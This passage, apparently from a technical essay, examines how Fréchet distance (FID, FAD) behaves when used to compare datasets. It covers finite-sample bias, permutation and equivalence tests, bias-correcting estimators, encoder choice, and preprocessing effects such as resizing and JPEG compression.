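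When the distributions differ and the sample size *n* is large, the estimate is approximately normal around the true distance, with an error of order 1/√*n*. This approximation leaves out the finite-sample bias because the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/*n*. At practical sample sizes, however, the bias can be far larger than the random error. In the 512-dimensional example, with a true distance of 5 due entirely to a shift in the means, the approximation gives a standard deviation of about 0.06, but the estimate averages 18.2. A confidence interval based on the approximation would therefore miss the true distance by a wide margin.

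Chen and colleagues prove that this imbalance between bias and variance gets worse as the dimension *d* grows. They compare a sample of size *n* with a known Gaussian and show that the bias can be of order *d*²/*n*, while the variance is at most of order *d*/*n* + *d*²/*n*².

For the equal case, the limit printed in the paper by Rippl and colleagues is twice as large as it should be, because it omits a factor of ½ that appears in the theorem they apply. In the evenly spread example, the printed formula would give a threshold of about 26.6 instead of 13.3, and a true distance of 13 could go unnoticed.

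This error probably explains why Clément-Cottuz, Bérar and Gasso (2026), in *Two-sample test with Wasserstein distance on Gaussian samples*, found the printed limit far from the distribution in their simulations. They propose a log-normal approximation instead, which treats the logarithm of the distance as normal. It covers one-dimensional data with at least 20 items per sample. For samples of 20 to 500 items, the probability of staying below the 5% threshold was within 0.003 of the intended value.

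Their statistic is the squared Wasserstein distance between the samples themselves. Unlike FD, it also responds to differences in shape between distributions with the same mean and variance. For data with more than one dimension, they run a separate one-dimensional test along each principal axis and reject the null hypothesis if any of those tests rejects it. They tried this in eight dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.000025 to keep the overall rate at 5%, and nobody has shown that the approximation is accurate that far into the tail.

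### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails at equality

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate sampling error without a formula. It draws *n* items with replacement from each sample, recomputes the statistic and repeats this many times. Rippl and colleagues show that it works for FD when the distributions differ, but that when they are equal, the resamples must be much smaller than *n*.

If two distributions are equal, the gap *e* between their sample means is pure sampling error and contributes *e*² to FD. The bootstrap goes wrong by treating *e* as a real difference and adding a new error *e*\* of similar size. The resampled contribution is (*e* + *e*\*)², or *e*² + 2*ee*\* + *e*\*², which includes both errors and a middle term that has no counterpart in the real sampling process.

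In the 512-dimensional example, bootstrapped distances would average about 26.5, because resampling adds another 13.2 to the observed distance of 13.2. They would rarely differ from that average by more than 0.2, so the usual interval would exclude both the true distance of zero and the observed distance.

Smaller resamples of *m* items solve this in theory, because the original sample's error becomes negligible next to the resampling error. But the limit law holds only if *m* is far below the sample size *n* and far above the embedding dimension *d*. With 10,000 items and 512 dimensions, hardly any value of *m* meets both conditions.

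### The permutation test

A permutation test builds the null distribution from the data themselves:

1. Choose a significance level, such as 5%, and the number of shuffles *L*.
2. Compute FD between the sample from A and the sample from B.
3. Pool all the embeddings, shuffle them and divide them into two groups of the original sizes.
4. Compute FD between the two groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are *L* shuffled distances, and count the number *k* that reach or exceed the observed one.
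6. Compute p = (1 + *k*)/(*L* + 1), and reject the null hypothesis if p is at or below the chosen level.

With 999 shuffles, of which 12 reach the observed distance, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that such a test is valid whenever the pooled items are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the items is equally likely. This condition holds if all the items are independent draws from one distribution. The real labelling is then equivalent to one more random shuffle, so the observed distance is equally likely to take any rank among the *L* + 1 distances, apart from ties. The 1 in the formula counts the real labelling; without it, p could be zero even when the null hypothesis is true.

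This argument doesn't require Gaussian embeddings, large samples or an unbiased estimate. Every shuffled distance has the same kind of finite-sample bias as the observed one, so the bias can't produce a false alarm. In an example from Chen, two sets of 512 real ImageNet images had an FID of 58.6, which looks large, but a permutation test using a different statistic gave p = 0.328.

The permutation test can also use every item, unlike an internal baseline, because the shuffled groups are as large as the original samples. The baselines are still useful for estimating the excess, since a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. With 999 shuffles, p can't go below 0.001, so it is the same whether the observed distance is just above the largest shuffled distance or a hundred times larger.

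The main drawback is computation time. The encoder runs only once, but every shuffle needs new covariance matrices and a new matrix root. With 10,000 items per sample and 2,048 dimensions, the rule *nd*² + *d*³ gives about 50 billion operations per distance, before constant factors. If one distance takes ten seconds, 999 shuffles take nearly three hours. Computing the sums needed for the covariance matrix once for the pooled data saves time, because each shuffle then requires new sums for only one group, and subtraction gives the other's.

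### When shuffling gives the wrong answer

Related items make the test reject far too often. In the earlier example with five photographs per patient, the distance was about 26 between samples from different patients, but only 13.2 after a random split that ignored the patients. Shuffling individual photographs has the same effect as that split, so the observed distance would exceed every shuffled one, and the test would reject for any two hospitals.

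The remedy is again to keep groups whole, here by shuffling patients instead of photographs. This limits the evidence that a few large groups can provide. If A and B each contain data from three hospitals, there are only 20 ways to assign three of the six hospitals to A and the rest to B. Swapping A and B leaves FD unchanged, so each FD value occurs at least twice among the 20, and p can't go below 2/20 = 0.1 however many images each hospital contributes. With four hospitals on each side, the smallest possible p is 2/70, or about 0.03.

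The encoder can also break exchangeability. If it was trained on A's items but not B's, it may embed the two datasets differently even if they came from the same source. The test would then detect the encoder's training history. Researchers should therefore use an encoder trained on neither dataset, or on both in the same way.

### Comparing many datasets

A test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis one time in twenty. The dermatology atlas has 406 pairs of collections, so about 20 pairs would appear to differ even if all the collections came from one distribution.

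Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control*, study how to compare several datasets with one reference while limiting the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the reported differences. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the *M* p-values, one per comparison, and finds the largest rank *r* at which the *r*th smallest is at most *r*/*M* times the chosen rate. It then rejects the null hypothesis for the comparisons with the *r* smallest p-values.

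For this procedure, permutation tests need enough shuffles to produce small p-values. If a researcher compares one skin-image collection with the other 28 and only one of the 28 differs, the p-value for that comparison may have to be as low as 0.05/28, or 0.0018. Reaching that value takes at least 559 shuffles, so the procedure could not detect the difference with only 99.

The shared reference also complicates the comparisons, because an unusual reference sample affects all of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent p-values and for certain kinds of positive dependence. Lee and colleagues prove that their p-values have the right kind of dependence, but their tests compare a quantile of a single score per item, not FD. Using a separate part of the reference for each comparison would make the p-values independent, but with FD the smaller samples would raise the baseline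 and make real differences harder to detect.

### How small a difference can the test detect?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a given difference. Suppose B matches A in the 512-dimensional example except for a shift of half a standard deviation in one coordinate. The shift adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the true FD.

The table compares this with how much FD varies by chance under the null hypothesis. It uses the approximate formulas for Gaussian data and a 5% significance level. The approximation is roughest in the first row because *n* is only about twice *d*.

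| Items per sample | Average null distance | Standard deviation of null distances | Size of the 0.25 shift in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 132 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 2,500 | 53 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 26.5 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 13.2 | 0.05 | 4.8 | over 99% |

The test almost always detects the shift with 10,000 items per sample, even though 0.25 is less than 2% of the observed distance. With 1,000 items per sample, it misses the shift seven times out of eight.

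With 1,000 items per sample, a t-test on the affected coordinate alone would easily detect the shift, finding a gap of about eleven standard errors. In the full FD, sampling error from the 131,328 distinct covariance entries, none of which has changed, hides the shift. The mean term alone would do much better. Its null standard deviation is 0.064 at this sample size, so the shift raises it by nearly four standard deviations. Separate permutation tests on the two terms are therefore also worth running, as long as the analysis plan specifies them in advance and accounts for the extra tests.

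Differences in spread can also be hard to detect. In Chen's simulations with 100 dimensions, FID detected a 5% shrinkage only 75% of the time, even with 1,000 items per sample.

### Detectable, important and close enough

Larger samples let the test detect smaller shifts. With a million items per sample, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in one coordinate is as easy to detect as a shift of 0.5 standard deviations with 10,000. Few users of a dataset would care about a shift that small. A tiny p-value therefore shows that a difference exists, but the excess and the second baseline are better guides to whether it matters.

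Failing to reject doesn't show that two datasets match either. In the table's first row, the test fails to reject 88% of the time even though the datasets differ by half a standard deviation in one coordinate. A researcher who wanted to report a match could use a small sample.

*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) proposes the null hypothesis that the distance is at most some tolerance ε, which prevents trivial differences from causing a rejection when samples are large. It also recommends reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance". I think that goes too far, because a test on a small sample can fail to reject even when the true distance is well above ε.

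An equivalence test, like those of Liu and Gandy, instead takes a distance of at least δ as its null hypothesis, so only a rejection supports a match. Rippl and colleagues suggest a test of this kind for FD. It would require:

- a value of δ chosen before the comparison, for instance from a second baseline;
- an estimate of the true distance, such as the excess;
- the standard error of that estimate when the true distance is δ;
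- enough data to make this standard error much smaller than δ.

In the 512-dimensional example, suppose δ = 1 and, for simplicity, that the average baseline is known exactly. With 10,000 items per sample, the standard error at a true distance of 1 is about 0.06, so two datasets pass the test as a match if their excess is below about 0.90. The datasets with the half-standard-deviation shift would have an excess of around 0.25 and pass easily. The permutation test would still reject their equality. Both results can be correct because the datasets differ by less than the tolerance.

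With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.52, and the excess would have to be below 0.14 to count as a match. Even two identical distributions would pass only about 60% of the time, so a small sample now makes a match harder to establish, as it should.

These calculations use a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when δ is small because the distance is not normally distributed near zero. Liu and Gandy found that equivalence tests based on this approximation can then produce too many false matches. Their alternative uses MMD, which satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions can't exceed the distance between their samples plus the distance from each sample to its own distribution. They estimate those last two distances with a bootstrap and report a match only if the total is below the tolerance. This controls false matches better but makes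 true matches harder to establish.

The square root of FD also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the same approach would work here, but it would be extremely conservative. In the example with 10,000 items, each sample has an FD of about 6.6 from its own distribution, and the FD between the two samples is 13.2. Adding the square roots of these three distances and squaring the total gives about 77, so the test couldn't show that even identical distributions were equivalent unless the tolerance was at least that large. With a million items per sample, the minimum tolerance would fall to about 0.8.

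## What goes wrong with small samples, and what can be corrected?

FD is least reliable when a sample has few items relative to the number of embedding dimensions. Many datasets are small by that standard, including the skin-image collection PH2, with 200 images, and the dialogue corpora, with at most 150 samples each. Researchers can remove much of the resulting bias, but every correction either needs a minimum amount of data or gives up part of what FD measures.

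### Fewer items than dimensions

If *n* is no larger than the embedding dimension *d*, the sample covariance matrix is singular, meaning it has zero variance in at least one direction, as PH2's did. Many statistical formulas fail on a singular matrix because they need its inverse, which doesn't exist. FD needs only square roots, which every covariance matrix has, so the software still returns a number and the user may not notice anything wrong.

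The extreme case is two items per set. Suppose all four items come from the same Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in each of 512 dimensions.

- **Means.** Each sample mean has a variance of ½ in every dimension, so the gap between the two means has a variance of 1. Over 512 dimensions, the mean term averages 512.
- **Spread.** Two points lie on a line, so each covariance matrix has all its variance, 512 on average, in one direction. The two traces add up to 1,024.
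- **Match.** FD then subtracts the part of the spread that the two sets share. Two random lines in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.035 (ignoring the sign), so this takes off only 2 × 512 × 0.035, or about 36.

The total is 512 + 1,024 − 36 = 1,500, although the two distributions are identical.

The table shows how this figure falls as the samples grow. The last column gives the result of the earlier approximation, *d*(*d*+5)/(2*n*).

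| Items per sample | Average FD between identical distributions | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 66,176 |
| 100 | 660 | 1,324 |
| 200 | 509 | 662 |
| 512 | 259 | 259 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The approximation works down to *n* = *d* only because this example has equal variances and equal sample sizes. Below that point, the approximation is far too high and the baseline no longer shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, which matters for any correction that relies on this pattern. Going from 100 to 200 items, for example, lowers the baseline by less than a quarter.

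### Equal sample sizes can still reverse a ranking

Using the same *n* for every comparison doesn't make the bias equal, because the bias also depends on the covariance matrices.

Suppose we compare two datasets with a reference set that has a variance of 1 in each of 512 dimensions. One has the same distribution as the reference, and the other is the earlier dataset with 10% less variance, at a true distance of 1.35. With 1,000 items per sample, the matching dataset scores 132 on average and the other 127. The wrong dataset looks closer because its lower variance reduces the sampling error by more than the real difference adds. The standard deviation of these distances is only about 0.5, so repeating the comparison would almost always give the same wrong answer. With 10,000 items per sample, the matching dataset correctly scores lower.

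Bińkowski and colleagues prove that sampling error can reverse the order of two estimated distances, even with one-dimensional Gaussians. They also construct a more realistic example with 2,048 dimensions, setting negative values to zero so that the data resemble Inception features. The true distances of two distributions from a known reference are 1,123.0 and 1,114.8. With 50,000 items, the estimates average 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, because sampling error adds 10.7 to the first and 21.4 to the second. The estimated order was wrong in all 100 repetitions with 50,000 items and right in all 100 with 100,000 items.

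The same reversal occurs with real image generators. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* compares two generators with the same architecture from separate training runs. Which one has the lower FID depends on the sample size, and they tie at a size in between. The paper concludes that researchers should never compare generators by their FID at a finite sample size.

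That advice is stricter than necessary when the gap is large. Chen and colleagues measured the error of the plug-in estimate for seven generators trained on ImageNet. At 50,000 images, the error averaged 0.629, with a standard deviation of 0.027 across generators. Differences in bias that small would be far too small to explain a gap of 1 between two generators, but they might explain a gap of 0.03. Datasets from different sources can differ much more in variety than these generators' images do, so their biases may differ more too.

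### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

If the bias is proportional to 1/*n*, doubling the sample size halves it, and two measurements are enough to remove it. In the 512-dimensional example with a true distance of 5, FD averages 18.2 with 10,000 items per sample and 11.6 with 20,000. The drop of 6.6 is half of the original bias, so the other half must still be in the 11.6. Subtracting it gives

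$$2\times 11.6-18.2=5.$$

The same calculation corrects the estimates in the 2,048-dimensional example to 1,122.3 and 1,116.6, which are in the right order and within 2 of the true distances.

*Effectively Unbiased* introduced this method as FID∞. The method computes FID at 15 sample sizes, fits a straight line to the results as a function of 1/*n*, and takes the line's value at 1/*n* = 0. The sizes are evenly spaced between 5,000 and the full number of images. Even spacing in 1/*n* worked less well because it put most of the points at small sizes, where FID is noisier. As a check, the paper used 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions were close to the measured values.

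The paper keeps the statistics of the real images fixed, but a comparison of two datasets has sampling error on both sides. The procedure then becomes:

1. Take equally large pools of items from A and B.
2. Choose 10 to 15 sample sizes, the smallest of them well above *d*.
3. At each size, draw that many items from each pool without replacement and compute FD.
4. Fit a straight line to FD as a function of 1/*n* and read off its value at 1/*n* = 0.
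5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with pairs of disjoint samples from A alone, and then from B alone. Both lines should end near zero.

If B stayed at 20,000 items while only A's samples changed in size, the line in the example would end at 8.3 instead of 5, because B's share of the bias would remain. If the samples were drawn with replacement, the line would end at the distance between the two pools themselves, which is 11.6 for pools of 20,000, so the extrapolation would correct none of the bias.

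Step 5 shows whether the samples are large enough for straight-line extrapolation. In 512 dimensions, samples from two identical distributions score 660 with 100 items and 509 with 200. Extrapolating from these scores gives 2 × 509 − 660, or about 360, but the correct value is zero.

### Extrapolation for audio

Researchers mostly use the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), the audio version of FD, to evaluate music generators. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) found the same bias in FAD. Scores generally fell as the sample grew, at a rate that depended on both the music generator and the encoder. The encoders they tested produce between 128 and 1,024 numbers per frame (a short stretch of sound). They point out that papers introducing music generators typically don't disclose the sample size, so readers can't tell how much of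 a published score is bias.

Their remedy, FAD∞, fits a straight line in the same way, and the line matched their data reasonably well. However, they describe drawing the frames with replacement, which would leave the bias of the full set in the result. (*Effectively Unbiased* also uses the phrase "with replacement", but Chen and colleagues checked its code and found that it draws without replacement at each size.)

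Audio frames from the same clip also aren't independent. The MERT encoder produces a new embedding every 0.013 seconds, so a ten-second clip yields more than 700 of them, each based on about five seconds of sound. Extrapolating to infinitely many frames from the same clips doesn't predict the distance for infinitely many clips. Predicting that would require drawing whole clips at each sample size, just as one would keep a patient's images together.

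### Better estimators

No method can remove the bias completely for every kind of data. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this by mixing two distributions in proportions α and 1 − α. The average result of any estimator that uses *n* items is a polynomial in α of degree *n* or less. The true FD of the mixture contains the square root of its variance, which is not a polynomial in α, so the two can't agree for every mixture. The proof doesn't rule out an estimator with a very small bias.

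In October 2026, Chen and colleagues worked out how many items different estimators need for a fixed accuracy when the data are Gaussian and one of the two distributions is known. With the plug-in estimator, the number can grow with *d*², where *d* is the number of dimensions. Straight-line extrapolation reduces this to *d*^1.5, and a curve that also includes a 1/*n*² term reduces it to *d*^1.33. As higher-order terms are added, the growth approaches *d*. For 2,048 dimensions, the first three powers are about 4.2 million, 93,000 and 26,000. These figures leave out constant factors, so they aren't recommended sample sizes, but they show how much the choice of estimator can matter.

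Their other new method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), needs a sample that grows only in proportion to *d*, and they prove that no estimator can do better. The plug-in estimator is biased because it multiplies an error by itself, which never gives a negative result. Multiplying two estimates of the same quantity from separate batches avoids this bias, because their errors are independent and cancel on average. RTD uses part of the data for a rough estimate of the covariance matrix. It then writes the remaining error in the covariance term as a series of products and estimates each product's factors from separate batches.

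They tested the estimators on the seven ImageNet generators. Because the true distances are unknown, they measured the errors against RTD estimates from 300,000 images. These estimates ranged from 0.33 to 1.96 on Inception features.

| Estimator | Average error with 10,000 images | Average error with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| Straight-line extrapolation (FID∞) | 0.21 | 0.14 |
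| Second-order extrapolation, with larger samples weighted more | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RTD | 101.6 | 0.08 |

With 10,000 images, the second-order method is about as accurate as FID∞ is with 50,000. The plug-in estimate's error at that size is larger than any of the distances being measured. RTD is the most accurate method with 50,000 images but fails completely with 10,000, when its rough covariance estimate uses only about 6,000 items in 2,048 dimensions. It would be a poor choice for small datasets, despite having the best theoretical guarantee.

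Straight-line extrapolation can fail too. In the earlier simulation with 5,000 dimensions and a true distance of 5, it gave −9.1, but a distance can't be negative. The smallest of the 15 samples had only 5,000 items, one per dimension, and at that size the bias is no longer proportional to 1/*n*. According to the paper's bias formula, using only samples of 50,000 and 100,000 items would have given about 4.6. The usual minimum of 5,000 items therefore doesn't suit every encoder.

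All these guarantees assume that one distribution is known exactly. That is reasonable when comparing a generator's images with a large, fixed public dataset, but comparing two datasets requires estimating both distributions. Extrapolation should still work if both samples shrink together, because each contributes an error of order 1/*n*. RTD would need a new derivation, since its series treats only one covariance matrix as uncertain. Until someone tests these methods on pairs of finite datasets, the within-set check in step 5 is the best evidence that a correction has worked.

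### Fewer dimensions

Reducing the number of dimensions lowers the baseline sharply. With 1,000 items per sample, keeping 32 of the 512 equally strong directions cuts the baseline from 132 to 0.6 and its standard deviation from 0.52 to 0.04.

Whether this helps depends on which directions remain. In the earlier example, a shift of half a standard deviation in one coordinate adds 0.25 to FD, which is about half of the baseline's standard deviation in the full space. If the 32 directions include the shifted coordinate, the same 0.25 is about seven of the baseline's standard deviations in those directions, and the shift is easy to detect. If the directions are random, they keep on average only one sixteenth of the 0.25. That is less than half a standard deviation, so the shift is no easier to detect than in the full space.

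Researchers often reduce the dimension by keeping the first principal components of the pooled data. This works if the datasets differ along those directions, but any difference in a discarded low-variance direction is lost. Choosing the directions that best separate A from B is riskier. With enough dimensions, some directions will separate any two samples by chance, so the researcher has to choose them using separate data or choose them again in every shuffle of a permutation test.

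Projecting both datasets onto the same directions cannot increase the true FD. An excess in the reduced space is therefore evidence of a difference in the full space, but finding no excess doesn't show that the full distributions match.

### Covariance shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance matrix with a weighted average of that matrix and a simpler one, which often has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. The average is no longer singular, and it contains less of the sampling error, so the baseline falls.

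But it also contains less of any real difference. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the two sets differed only in their correlations (+0.8 and −0.8), and FD was 1.6. Giving the simpler matrix a weight of one half reduces the correlations to +0.4 and −0.4, and FD drops to 0.33. With full weight on the simpler matrix, FD would be zero.

Shrinkage is most useful when the researcher mainly cares about the means or has good reason to think the covariances are simple. The shrinkage weight has to be the same for both datasets and their baselines. Methods that choose it automatically, such as Ledoit and Wolf's, may shrink a small or noisy sample more than a large one, which can create a distance between two matching datasets.

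### A different encoder

A shorter embedding has fewer covariance entries to estimate, but other factors matter too. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) gives the usual rule that FID needs more than about 50,000 images, but the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that no single number suits every encoder. For the same seven generators, the table compares the average plug-in error with 50,000 images to the average distance estimated from 300,000.

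| Encoder | Numbers per image | Average error | Average distance | Error as a share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 47% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 6.94 | 120 | 6% |
| CLIP | 768 | 0.23 | 16.2 | 1.4% |

With the same images and sample size, sampling error is serious on Inception features and minor on CLIP features. DINOv2 has the largest absolute error, but it also puts a much larger distance between generated and real images. Borji similarly reports that encoders trained without labels often make FID more efficient with small samples.

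These shares apply to the difference between real and generated images. Two real datasets may differ in ways that barely change CLIP embeddings, so a pilot comparison on a known difference is safer than relying on the table. Researchers should also choose the encoder, like the test and the tolerance, before they see the result.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how much an FD estimate could vary, which a single value does not. In *Medical diffusion on a budget*, de Wilde, Saha and colleagues (2024) adapted Stable Diffusion to produce prostate scans and compared 1,000 generated images with 1,000 real ones, using an encoder trained on medical images. For their preferred settings, FD was 2.87, with a 95% interval of 1.34 to 5.32 from resampling the images 1,000 times.

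De Wilde and colleagues had tried twelve other settings, and eleven of the scores fall inside this interval. One of these settings used only five training images and produced very unrealistic scans, but it had the lowest score of all, 2.55. They rightly drew no firm conclusions from the scores and also judged the images by eye.

The wide interval in this case probably reflects mostly random variation, unlike in the 512-dimensional example, where bias dominated. A different generator scored 0.12 on the same measure, so the finite-sample bias of realistic scans is unlikely to be much larger than that. An interval is therefore only useful together with a baseline that shows how large the bias is.

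For a stricter comparison, de Wilde and colleagues suggest a permutation test on FD scores from many random subsets of images. Shuffling the images themselves would be better, because scores from overlapping subsets aren't independent and a researcher could make the p-value arbitrarily small by drawing more subsets.

### What an internal baseline can repair

An internal baseline corrects for sampling error in the means at any sample size. The error adds the same amount to the mean term whether or not the true means differ, so subtracting the average of the two baselines leaves, on average, the squared distance between the true means.

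This isn't true of the covariance term. The table compares two cases with the same true FD of 4.7 in 512 dimensions. In one, B's mean is shifted. In the other, B has the same mean as A but 20% more variance in every direction.

| Items per sample | Average excess, shifted mean | Average excess, 20% more variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 512 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

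With 100 items per sample, the excess captures little more than a third of the difference in variance. Small samples from any two distributions spread out in largely different directions, so FD is already high for both the baseline and the cross-set comparison, and a real difference in spread adds little to it. More random splits would make the excess of 1.7 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 4.7.

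Subtraction also becomes less accurate when the covariances differ greatly, even with larger samples. Suppose A has a variance of 1 in each of 512 directions, while B has the same total variance in only 32 of them. The true distance is 768. With 10,000 items per sample, the cross-set distance is about 768.3, because the two sets share few directions where errors can build up. The baselines are 13.2 for A and 0.95 for B, so subtracting their average gives 761. An error of 7 hardly matters for deciding whether A and B differ, but it could reverse the ranking of two datasets that are both about this far from A.

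A baseline can't make up for a lack of data either. Splitting a dataset of 200 items leaves at most 100 per sample. At that size, a single FD in the 512-dimensional example has a standard deviation of about 4, so a shift in the mean that adds 4.7 to the FD would often go undetected. The mean term alone has a baseline of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 0.64, so the same shift raises it by about seven standard deviations. For datasets as small as PH2, it makes sense to compare the means separately, with their own baseline and permutation test, and to treat any result about the covariances as tentative.

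## Which differences can the measure miss or exaggerate?

Even with unlimited data, FD can be zero for two datasets that differ, or large for two copies of the same pictures. The encoder loses information when it reduces each item to a vector, and the formula loses more when it reduces each dataset's vectors to a mean and a covariance matrix.

### Different data with the same mean and covariance

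A fair coin that gives −1 or +1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does a standard normal variable. The FD between them is therefore exactly zero, although the coin never gives a value near 0 and the normal variable often does. Moving one distribution onto the other requires an average squared distance of at least 0.40. FD is a lower bound on that minimum, but here it is uninformative because it is zero.

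The same thing can happen with real text. Suppose one direction of an embedding tracks how favourable a review is. One shop's reviews are half praise and half complaints, while another's are mostly mild with a few extremes. If the two sets have the same average and variance along this direction, it adds nothing to FD.

*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) fits a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The fit copies the data's mean and covariance, so FD is zero, but the best possible classifier would still tell the two apart with 65% accuracy. The paper also fits a Gaussian to images of handwritten 1s, and a neural network distinguished its samples from the real digits with 100% accuracy. FD on the raw pixels would have been close to zero. Comparing the third moment as well doesn't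 help much. Borji describes two visibly different distributions that agree in their first three moments, and neither FID nor the usual MMD score on Inception features can separate them.

Two independently collected datasets are unlikely to agree this closely by accident, because hundreds of means and many thousands of covariances would all have to match. A match is much more likely if someone selected or generated the data to make the distance small.

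Small groups of items are a more common problem. The table uses the 512-dimensional example with 10,000 items per sample, where the baseline has a standard deviation of 0.05. Datasets A and B match except for a few replaced items in B. The copied item lies at a typical distance from the centre.

| Replacement items in B | True FD | In standard deviations of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of one item | 0.05 | 1 |
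| 30 copies of one item | 0.35 | 7 |
| 100 copies of one item | 2.2 | 43 |
| 100 different items with twice the usual variance | 0.013 | 0.3 |

A hundred copies of one item change the Fréchet distance noticeably because they all add variance in the same direction, but a hundred unusual items with nothing in common barely change it. Those unusual items could be what an auditor is looking for, such as private records or illegal images.

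FD can rank pairs of datasets wrongly even when the embeddings contain the difference between them. On real ImageNet photographs, Bischoff and colleagues found a higher FID between two sets of non-dog pictures than between dogs and non-dogs. Three other distances on the same Inception embeddings ranked the pairs correctly, so the embeddings contained the difference. Sampling error is a likely cause of the FID result, since pictures of many kinds of object vary more than pictures of dogs and have a higher baseline.

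### ImageNet classes and the choice of image encoder

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) computed the statistics of 49,999 generated faces, added one more face and measured how strongly each region of it influenced FID. The most influential regions were usually outside the face, on things like seat belts and bow ties. Inception-v3 was trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet has classes for these objects but none for a person or a face. FID's features are only one layer away from the class scores.

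Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID without changing the generator. They produced 250,000 images, searched for sampling weights that minimized FID to the real photographs, and drew 50,000 images with those weights. FID fell by 42% to 72% across five datasets. For faces, it fell from 5.30 to 1.78, but the selected images looked no better. FD on CLIP features fell by only 4% to 11%, so most of the improvement was specific to ImageNet-trained features.

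For two collections of portraits, FID may therefore reflect differences in clothing and backgrounds more than differences in faces. A difference in age or expression could have little effect on it.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested whether other encoders agree better with people. More than 1,000 participants judged whether single images were real or generated, giving 207,000 responses on 41 sets of generated images. FD on DINOv2 features correlated strongly with how often people mistook generated images for real ones, while FD on Inception features did so only on CIFAR-10's small images. Replacing FD with a kernel distance or an extrapolated FD hardly changed the rankings, so the encoder mattered much more than the formula.

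Heatmaps suggested that this was because CLIP's features depended mostly on a few main objects, while DINOv2's also reflected the structure of the whole image. Encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture responded more to textures and shapes.

Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, which is good advice for judging realism. But an auditor comparing two sets of real photographs already knows they are realistic, and may care about other differences, such as the camera or the country. Even specialist encoders can give conflicting results in such comparisons, as the six pathology encoders did for the same two cohorts.

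### Resizing and compression

In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), Parmar, Zhang and Zhu shrank a set of face photographs from 1,024 pixels to the 299 that Inception-v3 takes, using different software each time. They then computed FID between each resized set and the one made with the bicubic filter in PIL, a Python image library. All the sets contain the same photographs, so sampling error does not contribute to the FID.

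| Resizing method | FID to PIL bicubic |
|---|---|
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 |
| Nearest pixel only | 7.43 |

A program that shrinks an image should first blur it, using a wider blur the more the image shrinks. PIL does this, but the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions used a blur of fixed width, which left jagged edges and false patterns. For comparison, images from StyleGAN2, a strong generator at the time, had an FID of about 3 to the same photographs.

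Compression had an even larger effect. Saving the 256-pixel photographs as JPEG files at PIL's default quality gave an FID of about 21 between them and the uncompressed originals, although the two versions look almost identical.

Parmar and colleagues released a library, clean-fid, that standardizes the resizing, and Lee and Kim used its features in 2026. This solves the problem within the FID calculation, but not for datasets that were already resized or compressed. If B comes from a website that compresses every upload, the auditor can compress A the same way before comparing them. Parmar and colleagues have some evidence that this helps. They lightly compressed the images from a generator trained on JPEG photographs of churches, and FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48.

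### What text encoders leave out

Many text encoders process only the beginning of a long text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a paper on private synthetic text, lists the default limits of five common sentence encoders, which range from 75 to 256 tokens, or roughly 55 to 190 English words. The software drops everything after the limit. CLIP's text encoder stops at 77 tokens. Two collections of contracts with the same opening clauses could therefore have an FD of zero even if the rest of their text differed.

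Even for texts within the encoder's length limit, the result depends on how the token vectors are combined. Language models that read from left to right produce one vector per token, and researchers often keep only the last vector or average them all. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens near the beginning of texts with random ones, and MAUVE on last-token vectors did not detect the damage. Averaging avoids this problem but discards information about how the token vectors vary around their average. With averaged vectors, inserting a meaningless token into the texts at a rate of 10% brought MAUVE close to its worst value, so the score couldn't distinguish moderate damage from severe damage.

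The last-token problem should also affect Fréchet distance (FD), because it arises in the embeddings. The saturation may not affect FD, because MAUVE has a fixed range and FD usually doesn't.

Other tests on embedding-based scores show what they respond to:

- **Order.** In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), MAUVE with the encoder RoBERTa was insensitive to switched sentences, but MAUVE with ELECTRA detected them.
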